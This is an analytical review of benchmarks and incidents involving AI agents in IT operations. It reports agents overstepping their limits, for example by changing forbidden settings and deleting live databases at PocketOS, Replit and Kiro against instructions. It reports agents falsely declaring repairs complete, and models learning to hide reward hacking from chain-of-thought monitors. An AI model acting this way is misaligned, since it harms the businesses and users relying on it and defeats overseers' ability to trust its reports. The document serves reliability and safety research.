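These were the most common problems across all the failed trials, including those where the agent never found the full fix. One trial can have several of them.

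| What went wrong | Failed trials, out of 1,948 |
|---|---|
| The original fault, or damage from it, remained | 809 |
| The change did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

Agents were especially likely to wrongly declare a task complete when it involved several faults. In 595 trials, the agent carried out only part of the reference solution. Only 15 of these trials passed, but the agent declared the job complete in 549 of the 595. Like the agents in SREGym that chased the first anomaly they saw, these agents found a real problem and stopped looking for others.

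Agents that carried on longer after their last correct action passed less often, which is surprising if stopping too early is a common mistake. Those that finished within two minutes of that action passed 72% of the time, compared with only 19% of the time for those that continued for ten minutes or more. Many of the slower agents probably used the extra time to make more changes. Agents that left the system alone after completing the fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept changing things.

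Some agents may have kept working because they could see that something was still wrong, in which case the delay was a sign of trouble rather than its cause. Fu and colleagues checked whether harder tasks explained the pattern and found that they did not. On eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that finished quickly did better than those that finished slowly. It is sensible for an agent to make the change and then watch the system under real traffic without touching it, much as Google's AI Operator does.

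More reasoning does not solve the problem. Eight of the ten models had five settings for how much they reason before acting. From the lowest setting to the highest, their pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, but the margin of error for that change runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8. The average cost of a trial more than doubled, from $1.46 to $3.38. That is little money during an outage, so a team might pay it anyway, but it should not expect much improvement.

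Switching to a newer model can help more. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 59%. But a newer model is not always much better. GPT-6 Sol passed 39%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margins of error are wide because there were only 20 tasks. The true pass rate on tasks like these could be anywhere from 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and from 39% to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the test can't show which of the two is better.

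The models also fail in different ways. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol ran out of time or steps in a quarter to a third of their failures. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7 did so less often, but in a quarter to a third of their failures they changed something they should have left alone. Two agents with the same pass rate can therefore pose quite different risks in production. One that runs out of time delays the repair by minutes and can hand over to an engineer, while one that changes the wrong setting may start a second incident.

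### Many failures at once

SREGym and Incident-Arena give the agent a failure that someone has already noticed. In SRE-Marathon, the agent has to notice failures itself. Every two minutes it reads the alerts and has to decide which of them belong together, what caused them, and what to do. Meanwhile, Tian and colleagues inject about 60 faults in an hour, several times as fast at the end as at the start. About six are active at once on average, and ten or eleven at the peak. Some are code changes that look ordinary and pass the usual tests, then break something.

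Each fault is worth one point, split equally between grouping its alerts correctly, identifying the service and the change responsible, and repairing it. An agent gets credit for a later part only if it has earned the earlier ones. Keep-agent, which groups alerts with fixed rules and then calls a model once per turn to diagnose them and plan repairs, had the highest score, 41.3 out of 100. Nearly all of that score came from grouping and diagnosis. Keep-agent was also the only system to complete all three stages for any fault, which it did three times across all its runs.

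A script that uses no language model came second, with a score of 33.5. It follows a fixed table, rolling back after error alerts, adding capacity when a service is overloaded, and restarting almost anything else. It also had the highest repair rate, at 2.4%. Claude Code and Codex, which did well in SREGym, scored between 8.1 and 20.4 here. But users experienced about 11% more errors and delays with the script than in a run where nobody did anything.

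That comparison is noisy. One agent, ORBIT, never changed anything, yet its users had 1% to 7% fewer errors and delays than in the run with no agent, so small differences in this measure mean little. The worst agent left users with 50% more errors and delays than they had with no agent, which is far outside that range.

The low repair rates reflect the test's time limits more than what agents can do in ordinary operations. The test removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent has 110 seconds per turn, so it gets a handful of turns at most. Meta's Diviner, which takes a median of 15 minutes per diagnosis, would usually have been too late. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service, tried two configuration changes that did not help, had a third rejected, and then chose the correct rollback two minutes before the fault expired, which was too late for the rollback to take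 effect. The score would have been higher if correct but late repairs had counted.

Tian and colleagues also chose cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and kept the cost of each run below $8. They acknowledge that stronger models exist, and they designed the fault rate as a stress test, not to represent a typical hour. The same agent on the same application scored from 7.3 to 20.1 depending on the fault schedule. Every system in the ranking was tested on the same schedules, which makes the comparison fair, but different schedules could have changed the order.

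The researchers tested a simple agent under lighter pressure by giving it fewer faults and leaving each one open until the end of the run.

| Faults per run | Share repaired | Share grouped, diagnosed and repaired | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 25.4 |

The longer time limit probably explains part of the improvement, so the table does not isolate the effect of having more faults at once. But the drop between five faults and ten is steep, and those two conditions are much more alike. The agent grouped alerts almost as well under heavy load as without it, but it lost the ability to make repairs. As the load rose in the main test, it made nine times as many calls to report on incidents but very few extra changes.

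If agents cope badly with overlapping failures, they will be least useful during the busy periods when engineers most want help. This matters for the argument that organisations need agents because incidents are multiplying. A team that expects busy periods should test its agent on several failures at once and compare the agent with the scripts the team already has.

### Average success and consistency

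A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same incidents each time, which matters a great deal for deciding what it may do alone. Suppose two agents each repair 60% of test incidents. One always repairs the same 60% and never repairs the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of repairing any given incident. The first is much easier to use because the team can let it handle the incidents it always repairs and send the rest to engineers. The team can't divide the work this way with the second agent, because it is equally likely to fail on every incident.

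Repeating each test several times shows the difference between the two agents. If an agent has a probability *p* of repairing a certain incident, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is *pᵏ*. The second agent's chance of five successes in a row is therefore 0.6⁵, or about 8%, while the first agent succeeds five times in a row on 60% of incidents.

Fu and colleagues did this calculation for each task and averaged the results over all 20.

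| Model | One success | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% | 13.8% |

GPT-6 Astra falls between the two imaginary agents. If it had the same 59% chance on every task, it would pass five times in a row only 7% of the time. It actually does so 32.8% of the time because its successes are concentrated in certain tasks. In 15 attempts at each task, it passed three tasks every time and failed four every time. Its results on the other 13 were mixed. It passed four of those 8 times out of 15, so a team that tried the agent once on one of them would learn almost nothing from the result.

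In the bottom two rows, GPT-6 Sol passes slightly more often on average than GPT-5.6 Sol but is less likely to pass the same task five times in a row. The difference is small and could be chance, but it fits the argument in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that making an agent more capable does not automatically make it more reliable, so the two need separate measurements. Drawing on industries where failures can kill people, the paper divides reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety (how bad the failures are).

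By that standard, most of these tests measure only part of reliability. SREGym's background noise tests robustness, and Incident-Arena's safety gate catches some harmful changes, although it gives a minor slip the same score as a disaster. Predictability, an agent's ability to tell when it is likely to fail, gets the least attention. It may matter most in practice, since an agent that expects to fail can call an engineer. The 11 false reports of success on the rigged task and the 549 partial repairs that agents declared complete are discouraging.

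Showing that an agent is consistent also takes many runs. An agent that succeeds only 82% of the time would still pass 15 out of 15 trials about once in 20 attempts. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a team needs about 300 runs without a failure. Trials cost $3.38 on average at the highest reasoning setting, so 300 runs of one kind of incident would cost about $1,000 in model fees. A team can afford that for the few kinds of incident it wants the agent to handle alone, but the result is reliable only if the test incidents vary as much as the real ones.

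## Checking whether the agent stays within its task

An agent can take the right kind of action on the wrong object. Suppose the shop's servers are short of disk space, and an engineer tells the agent to delete the old checkout release. The shop keeps three earlier releases, and the agent deletes the newest, which the team would need for its next rollback, then reports that it has freed the space. Or it picks the right release but runs a command that deletes everything more than a week old. Either way the shop keeps working, and nobody notices until the next incident.

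Repair tests catch only some of these mistakes. An agent fails Incident-Arena if it changes settings outside the task. But the agent in a repair test has a clear goal, to get the service working again. Everyday requests are often vaguer, because the person writing them knows which release or database they mean and assumes the agent does too.

### Unclear instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a test of what agents do with vague requests. It covers 69 kinds of routine task, such as restarting a service, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, each based on a real incident, a published security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

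For each task they wrote one fully explicit instruction, then produced 31 other versions by swapping phrases. Three things vary.

| What varies | Versions | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 4 | The instruction states exactly what to do | It gives little context and hints that the system is live |
| The target | 4 | It names one object in full | It says something like "the old one", which fits several objects |
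| The reach of the consequences | 2 | A mistake would stay contained | A mistake would spread through a shared or live system, with no way to undo it |

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per task and 2,208 in all. The system, the tools and the correct action stay the same when the wording changes, so any consistent change in behaviour comes from the instruction.

A program compares the system before and after each run. A run is safe only if the agent makes the intended change and no other. An agent can cross a boundary by changing the wrong object, by doing more than the task required (for example, with too broad a command), or both. The agents worked in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off, so nobody could stop a bad command.

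| Agent and model | Runs in which it acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of runs in which it acted | Runs in which it asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
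| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

In the paper, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The abstract wrongly applies the higher range to all runs, but the introduction correctly limits it to runs in which the agent acted. Claude Code, for example, crossed a boundary in 27.0% of all runs and acted safely in 21.4%. It therefore acted in 48.4% of runs and crossed a boundary in 55.8% of those.

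Four of the five combinations did about equally badly once they acted, so they differ mostly in how often they acted. DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked a question. It had the most safe runs (36.8%) as well as the most violations, and a test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

Ji and colleagues recommend software that gives the agent an explicit way to ask the user a question, but their results only weakly support this. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, yet it crossed a boundary just as often, and its share of safe runs was lower, at 15.5% in Codex compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions more than wrong ones, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

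The next table pools runs from all five combinations, counting only those in which the agent acted. The results are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, which contributed the most runs. A run can count in both of the last two columns.

| Instruction | Safe | Changed the wrong object | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named in full | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target least clear | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
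| Action stated in full | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Low stakes | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| High stakes | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Unclear targets caused most of the overreach. When several objects could have been the target, the agents usually picked a plausible one and changed it without checking. Vague wording about the action caused fewer problems, probably because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. Naming the target takes little effort and helps a lot, but agents still exceeded their task in almost a third of the runs where the target was named.

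The agents acted almost as often when there were signs of high stakes, in 64.0% of runs compared with 65.5% of low-stakes runs. Part of this is reasonable, since an engineer who names the exact action and target on a live system usually wants the agent to go ahead. But three quarters of the instructions left the target at least partly unclear. If high stakes had made the agents much more careful with those instructions, the overall high-stakes rate would have been noticeably lower.

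The results were worst on the tasks closest to operations work. Agents went beyond their task in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other seven groups of tasks. A routing rule or an alert setting often covers several services, whereas deleting a branch affects only that branch. The 77.2% figure is rough because it comes from very few tasks (seven in the paper's list, three according to its discussion of limitations).

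Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a stress test and say the rates do not predict how often incidents happen. A real operator would have more context, and someone might have to approve the command. The scoring also counts only one action per task as correct, so it may penalise some defensible choices. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, and a company would probably not choose them for live systems today. Stronger models may guess less, but they still stray from their task, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did in Incident-Arena.

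A team can use this method to test its own agent without much work. The team needs a test copy of a system with two or three similar objects, some real requests from its ticket queue with the exact names removed, and a comparison of the system before and after the agent runs.

### Changes that nobody requested

Agents also add steps of their own to tasks that are clear and harmless. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents jobs that they can finish without touching anything off limits, and logs whatever else they do. In one example, three of four agents destroyed an old settings file. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the test as 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs. Claude Code made no unauthorised changes when the instructions stated what it could touch, but it made such changes in 17.1% of runs when the researchers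 deleted that statement. The review concludes that the agent was probably reacting to that statement and not working out the limits from the task.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate, 19.51% of harmless tasks, across four agent products. But its software searches for scenarios that provoke this behaviour, so the rate should be lower on ordinary tasks. The extra step can be serious. In one routine data migration, all four agent and model pairs shown leaked a live system's passwords.

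### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in China. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, and PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* gives the location, citing Reuters.

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026. Its article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* recounts that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to clean up a test system, but on a live one it takes the service down until the rebuild is complete. According to The Decoder, four unnamed people gave the newspaper this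 account. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says AWS never made the report public.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the interruption brief, without giving its own figure for the duration, and said no customer had asked about it. Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Yet the Financial Times quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so something may have gone wrong internally.

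Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards. It says it added numerous other safeguards, but this is the only one it names.

The argument resumed in March 2026 over outages of Amazon's shopping site, which Amazon says did not involve AWS. The site had four severe incidents in one week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. A briefing note for a meeting, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports, citing the newspaper, that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

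It is unclear what Amazon changed this time. According to the Financial Times, the note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg, citing CNBC, adds that it included a promise of "controlled friction" for releases to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts could be true if managers announced the rule and then dropped it, or if the extra checks apply to critical systems whatever tool the engineer uses. Amazon confirms only that it updated its internal guidance.

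Amazon says that only one of the March incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, having a person between the AI and the live system, as at the lowest levels of autonomy, did not stop the bad advice from being carried out.

### The PocketOS deletion

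PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described an incident on 24 April 2026 in a post the next day (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

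To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one request to delete the volume, which held the production database, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the volume's backups, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

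PocketOS got its data back, though many reports end with the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane confirmed the recovery, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), and both sides say it took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in direct contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked, but Crane had been publicly attacking Railway and had little reason to exaggerate its success.

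So the lasting damage was much smaller than it first looked. PocketOS's customers still went without recent records for most of a weekend, and PocketOS presumably had to merge the recovered data with anything customers had entered in the old copy.

News reports of this case contain errors that would matter to anyone counting incidents. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, records significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Thirty hours seems to be how long after the deletion Crane wrote the post. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread an order to "clean up unused resources", but Crane's post mentions no such order.

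Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case where the instruction did not enforce the intended scope. But in Crane's account, nobody had asked for a deletion, and the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without a request. The agent apparently meant to delete test storage and did not check what the volume contained. A clearer instruction might not have helped, and the case looks closer to the overeager behaviour in the tests above. The incident also weakens the idea that written limits are enough, even if a sentence about scope was enough for Claude Code in *Overeager Coding Agents*.

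### Other deletions

Few other cases are as well documented. The best known is from July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records that users had repeatedly told it not to. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites an X post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data.

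In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data (Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). As in the PocketOS and Replit cases, a coding agent could reach a live system, and operations agents have that access by design.

### "User error" and "agent error"

These outages required both user error and AI error, though Amazon presents them as alternatives. Kiro's decision to delete the environment would have had no effect if its role had lacked permission to do so, and the excessive permission would have stayed harmless, perhaps for years, if Kiro had chosen another way to make the change. *The Agent Incident Registry* makes the general point that harm comes from the model's behaviour combined with its credentials, its tools and the authority people have given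 it.

PocketOS has the longest list of causes, and different companies controlled them.

| Cause | Who could have prevented it | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted storage without a request and without checking what was in it | Anthropic and Cursor | Tom's Hardware had found no statement from either when it reported the recovery |
| A token with access to the whole account lay in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS and Railway | Railway said it would make each token's level of access clearer |
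| Requests sent by software deleted data at once, although deletions on Railway's website had a 48-hour delay | Railway | The delay now applies to both |
| Deleting the volume also made its backups look unavailable | Railway | Railway now delays deleting the backups as well |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that they cannot. Abdelwahab lists types that work only for one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave too much access. If that is right, calling the choice of token a user error is accurate but not very useful, because the next user would probably make the same mistake.

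Amazon is correct that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live service to make a change. Permissions determine what can go wrong, but how often it does depends on who or what is using them. However, a team that blames only the agent may wait for a better model and leave the permissions as they are. A better model could still make a bad deletion, though less often, unless its role lacked the right to delete. Giving agents separate identities with narrow permissions is therefore usually the first fix to make.

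The label also affects who pays and whose product looks unsafe. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service it disrupted, Railway sells hosting to people who use agents, and Crane had contacted lawyers, so all three had reasons to favour their own version. A team learns more by asking which single change would most easily have prevented the outage. At PocketOS, the 48-hour delay that Railway already used on its website would have been enough.

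### Why there is no accident rate

To calculate an accident rate, we need to know how many accidents happened and how many times one could have happened. News reports cover only some of the accidents and don't give the number of opportunities. Suppose agents wiped ten live databases in a year. That is one wipe per 10,000 changes if they made 100,000 changes to live systems, or one per 10 million if they made 100 million. The first rate would rule out most unsupervised use, while the second might be better than people manage.

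Larger collections of incidents also show how agents fail but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. *The Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and it separates real harm from demonstrations by researchers, which many lists mix together. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found 547 confirmed failures in complaints on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, and concludes that the worst of them happened during ordinary work, not attacks.

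The count of accidents is also unreliable. The public knows about the Kiro outage only because employees talked to a newspaper, and a company that quietly restores a database from backup has no reason to announce it. But a deletion by an AI agent gets far more attention than the same mistake by a tired engineer. GitLab lost production data in 2017 because an engineer deleted data from the wrong database, one of the incidents behind UnderSpecBench.

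Comparing agents with engineers would require the number of accidents per change for each group, on similar work with similar permissions. Companies may give agents easier jobs, which would make them look safer, or less supervision, which would make them look less safe. Other changes at a company can also affect the number of accidents. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, a rise in outages after Amazon adopted AI tools could be due to the job cuts rather than the tools.

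Test results don't show how often agents act unsafely in production. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents completed the task but behaved unsafely in 66.22% of 6,560 runs, and warns that this is not a production incident rate. Researchers choose test tasks that are likely to cause trouble. Gartner's finding that 95% of organisations had an agent-related incident within a year doesn't provide a rate of unsafe actions either, because it counts organisations.

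Records of ordinary use would be better evidence than news reports, which don't show how many sessions went without a problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also lists a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, a known total from which a rate can be calculated. But those are sessions with developers, and there seems to be no comparable public record for agents that change live systems.

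An organisation can compare its agent with its engineers by logging every change the agent makes to production and noting which ones affected the wrong object or went too far, including those that someone reversed in time. It should keep the same log for similar changes made by its engineers. Database deletions will be too rare to compare, but small mistakes about targets should be common enough to show a difference within months.

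## Finding failures that logs and explanations hide

A log of every change would show that an agent deleted the wrong release, but it helps less when the change looks right and the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Suppose saved-card payments fail at the shop again, shortly after another release. The agent rolls the release back, the failures stop five minutes later, and the agent writes that the new version had a bug. The failures were actually caused by a short outage at the payment company, which ended at about the same time as the rollback. Developers spend the next day looking for a bug that doesn't exist, and the shop has no plan for the payment company's next outage.

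The shop has an accurate record of what the agent did, but no record of what caused the failure. It also has the agent's written reasons, which are wrong even though the agent hid nothing. A complete action log shows only what the agent did, but a fluent explanation next to it can make readers think they also know why the agent did it and what caused the failure.

### Correct diagnoses without the evidence

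A diagnosis can also be right without being well founded. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The team injected 754 faults into two demonstration applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. They confirmed each fault had taken effect, then saved the output of a set of diagnostic tools. An agent can choose what to look up but cannot change anything. It receives the saved output, so every agent investigates exactly the same incident.

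The test has two main scores. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent names both the faulty component and the type of fault. Evidence closure is the share in which its lookups returned every fact needed to establish the cause. In one case, a service receives no traffic because its routing rule requires servers to have two labels and they have only one. The agent has to see that no servers are attached to the service, then look up both the rule and the servers' labels or open a configuration file that contains both. Only the tools' answers count toward evidence closure, so an agent can't raise that score by writing a better explanation.

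| Model | Shop, correct | Shop, evidence complete | Tickets, correct | Tickets, evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 62% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases, nearly half of its correct diagnoses there, and in 29.4% of the ticket cases. Fu and colleagues quote a slightly wider gap between accuracy (0.76) and closure (0.38), probably from an earlier version of the Cloud-OpsBench paper.

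Wang and colleagues read 100 of the correct but incomplete investigations to check whether the scoring had overlooked valid reasoning. Only five had established the cause by a route that the scoring missed. In 73, the agent had found a telling error message and stopped without tracing it to its source. In the other 22, it had guessed while other causes were still possible. However, the agents received a list of the possible components and fault types, which made guessing correctly easier than it would be in production. The test may therefore overstate how often an unsupported diagnosis is right.

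Whether the gap matters depends on the repair. In one ticket case, the login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw the refused connections and correctly reported that the port was wrong, but it never looked up the port the database was using, which was 3306. Someone acting on that diagnosis would not know what to change the setting to. In a shop case, response times rose from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent blamed a delay in the product catalogue's code. It never opened the code, which contained a deliberate three-second pause. A rollback would have fixed that fault without anyone reading the code. A team can therefore accept less evidence for a change that is easy to reverse, which also fits the earlier finding that agents often repair failures they have misdiagnosed.

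These are older models, and the program around the model makes a large difference. With GLM-5.1 in a simple loop, evidence was complete in 68% of shop cases and 38% of ticket cases. In Codex, the same model reached 83% and 81%. Accuracy also rose, but by less, and Codex used 2.3 times as much text per shop case. Much of the gap seems to come from the agent stopping early, which a team can work to reduce. More evidence does not guarantee a correct answer. On the ticket system, Codex had complete evidence in 81% of cases but the right diagnosis in only 67%.

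An agent can also name a cause that makes no sense. Fu and colleagues report that in ORCA-bench, a test by Gong, Choi and colleagues that uses recorded telemetry, the weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports. That is the worst result, not a typical one, and Fu and colleagues do not explain how the test separates implausible causes from ordinary mistakes. Unlike most tests, ORCA-bench also includes tasks with no fault to find, which make up 195 of its 1,079 tasks. A team can do the same by giving its agent some alerts from quiet days to see whether it ever concludes that nothing is wrong.

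### What written reasoning can show

To make Google's agents less opaque, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require each one to log the signals it used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its confidence. Engineers can read this chain of thought as the agent works. The software that carries out the agent's changes also keeps its own trace of those changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that these records together make every autonomous decision "fully auditable".

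Separate software records the agent's changes, so the model cannot leave any out. But the model generates the chain of thought itself, and an engineer can read all of it without learning whether it gives the real basis for the decision.

An agent's chain of thought is still worth reading. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), one model read another's chain of thought during coding tasks to look for reward hacking, which means earning a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. This could catch far more reward hacking than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitoring model was the weaker of the two. In operations, the equivalent shortcut would be silencing an alert without fixing the fault. If an agent writes that it is about to do this, its engineers have a useful warning.

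Training can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while it still takes them. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and a longer companion, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), describe how Google tested its latest large model in October 2026. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's passage on a small training run in which the training signal acted on the model's written thoughts as well as its work. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process could not see the thoughts, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure on the written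 thoughts caused the drop in mentions.

The result doesn't show that operations agents hide what they do. The run was small, it was not part of any model Google released, and the tasks were not incidents. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google continues to monitor chains of thought and calls this one of its most effective techniques. It also avoids training models against its monitors, to keep the reasoning informative.

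An admission of misconduct in an agent's reasoning is a good reason to stop the agent, but the absence of one is little evidence of good behaviour unless the engineer knows how the developer trained the model. A company that buys an agent usually doesn't know this. The problem can also arise when the developer hasn't penalised admissions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a common training setting, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, led a model to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

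Operations teams could create the same pressure themselves. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google have a language model grade their agents' intermediate reasoning every night against the records of human experts. This is a sensible way to find weak investigations, but an agent trained on these grades might learn to write reasoning that gets high grades without investigating any better. Google does not say that it trains agents this way. It scores the final mitigation separately, by exact comparison with the correct action, and that score is much harder to improve with good prose.

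In most incidents, unsupported reasoning is probably a bigger problem than concealed reasoning, and it is easier to detect. An engineer can search the agent's log for a query that supports each factual claim in the explanation. In the login case, the log contained no lookup of the database's real port.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Operations teams had trouble explaining their automation long before they used language models. Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Some services there did not fully recover until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to conventional, rule-based software.

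Other systems find DynamoDB through DNS, which works like a telephone directory for computers. One AWS program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the directory stays up to date if one copy fails. That night, they interacted in an unlucky order:

1. One enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
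2. The planner kept producing newer plans, and another enactor quickly applied the newest.
3. The delayed enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newest plan with its own old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The faster enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the old plan that was now in use, and with it every address for DynamoDB.

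The deletion also left the directory in a state that no enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began.

AWS calls this a latent defect. It lay in how the programs worked together, and each program did what it was designed to do. Either enactor's action log would probably have looked normal. One enactor checked a plan and applied it, and the other applied a plan and deleted some old ones. The cause becomes visible only when someone puts both logs on one timeline and knows that the result of the age check can go out of date.

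A later stage of the same outage involved load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. AWS's systems were bringing new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed on some working equipment. The alternating results overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover. The failover is meant to remove unhealthy equipment, but it took working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by switching the failover off.

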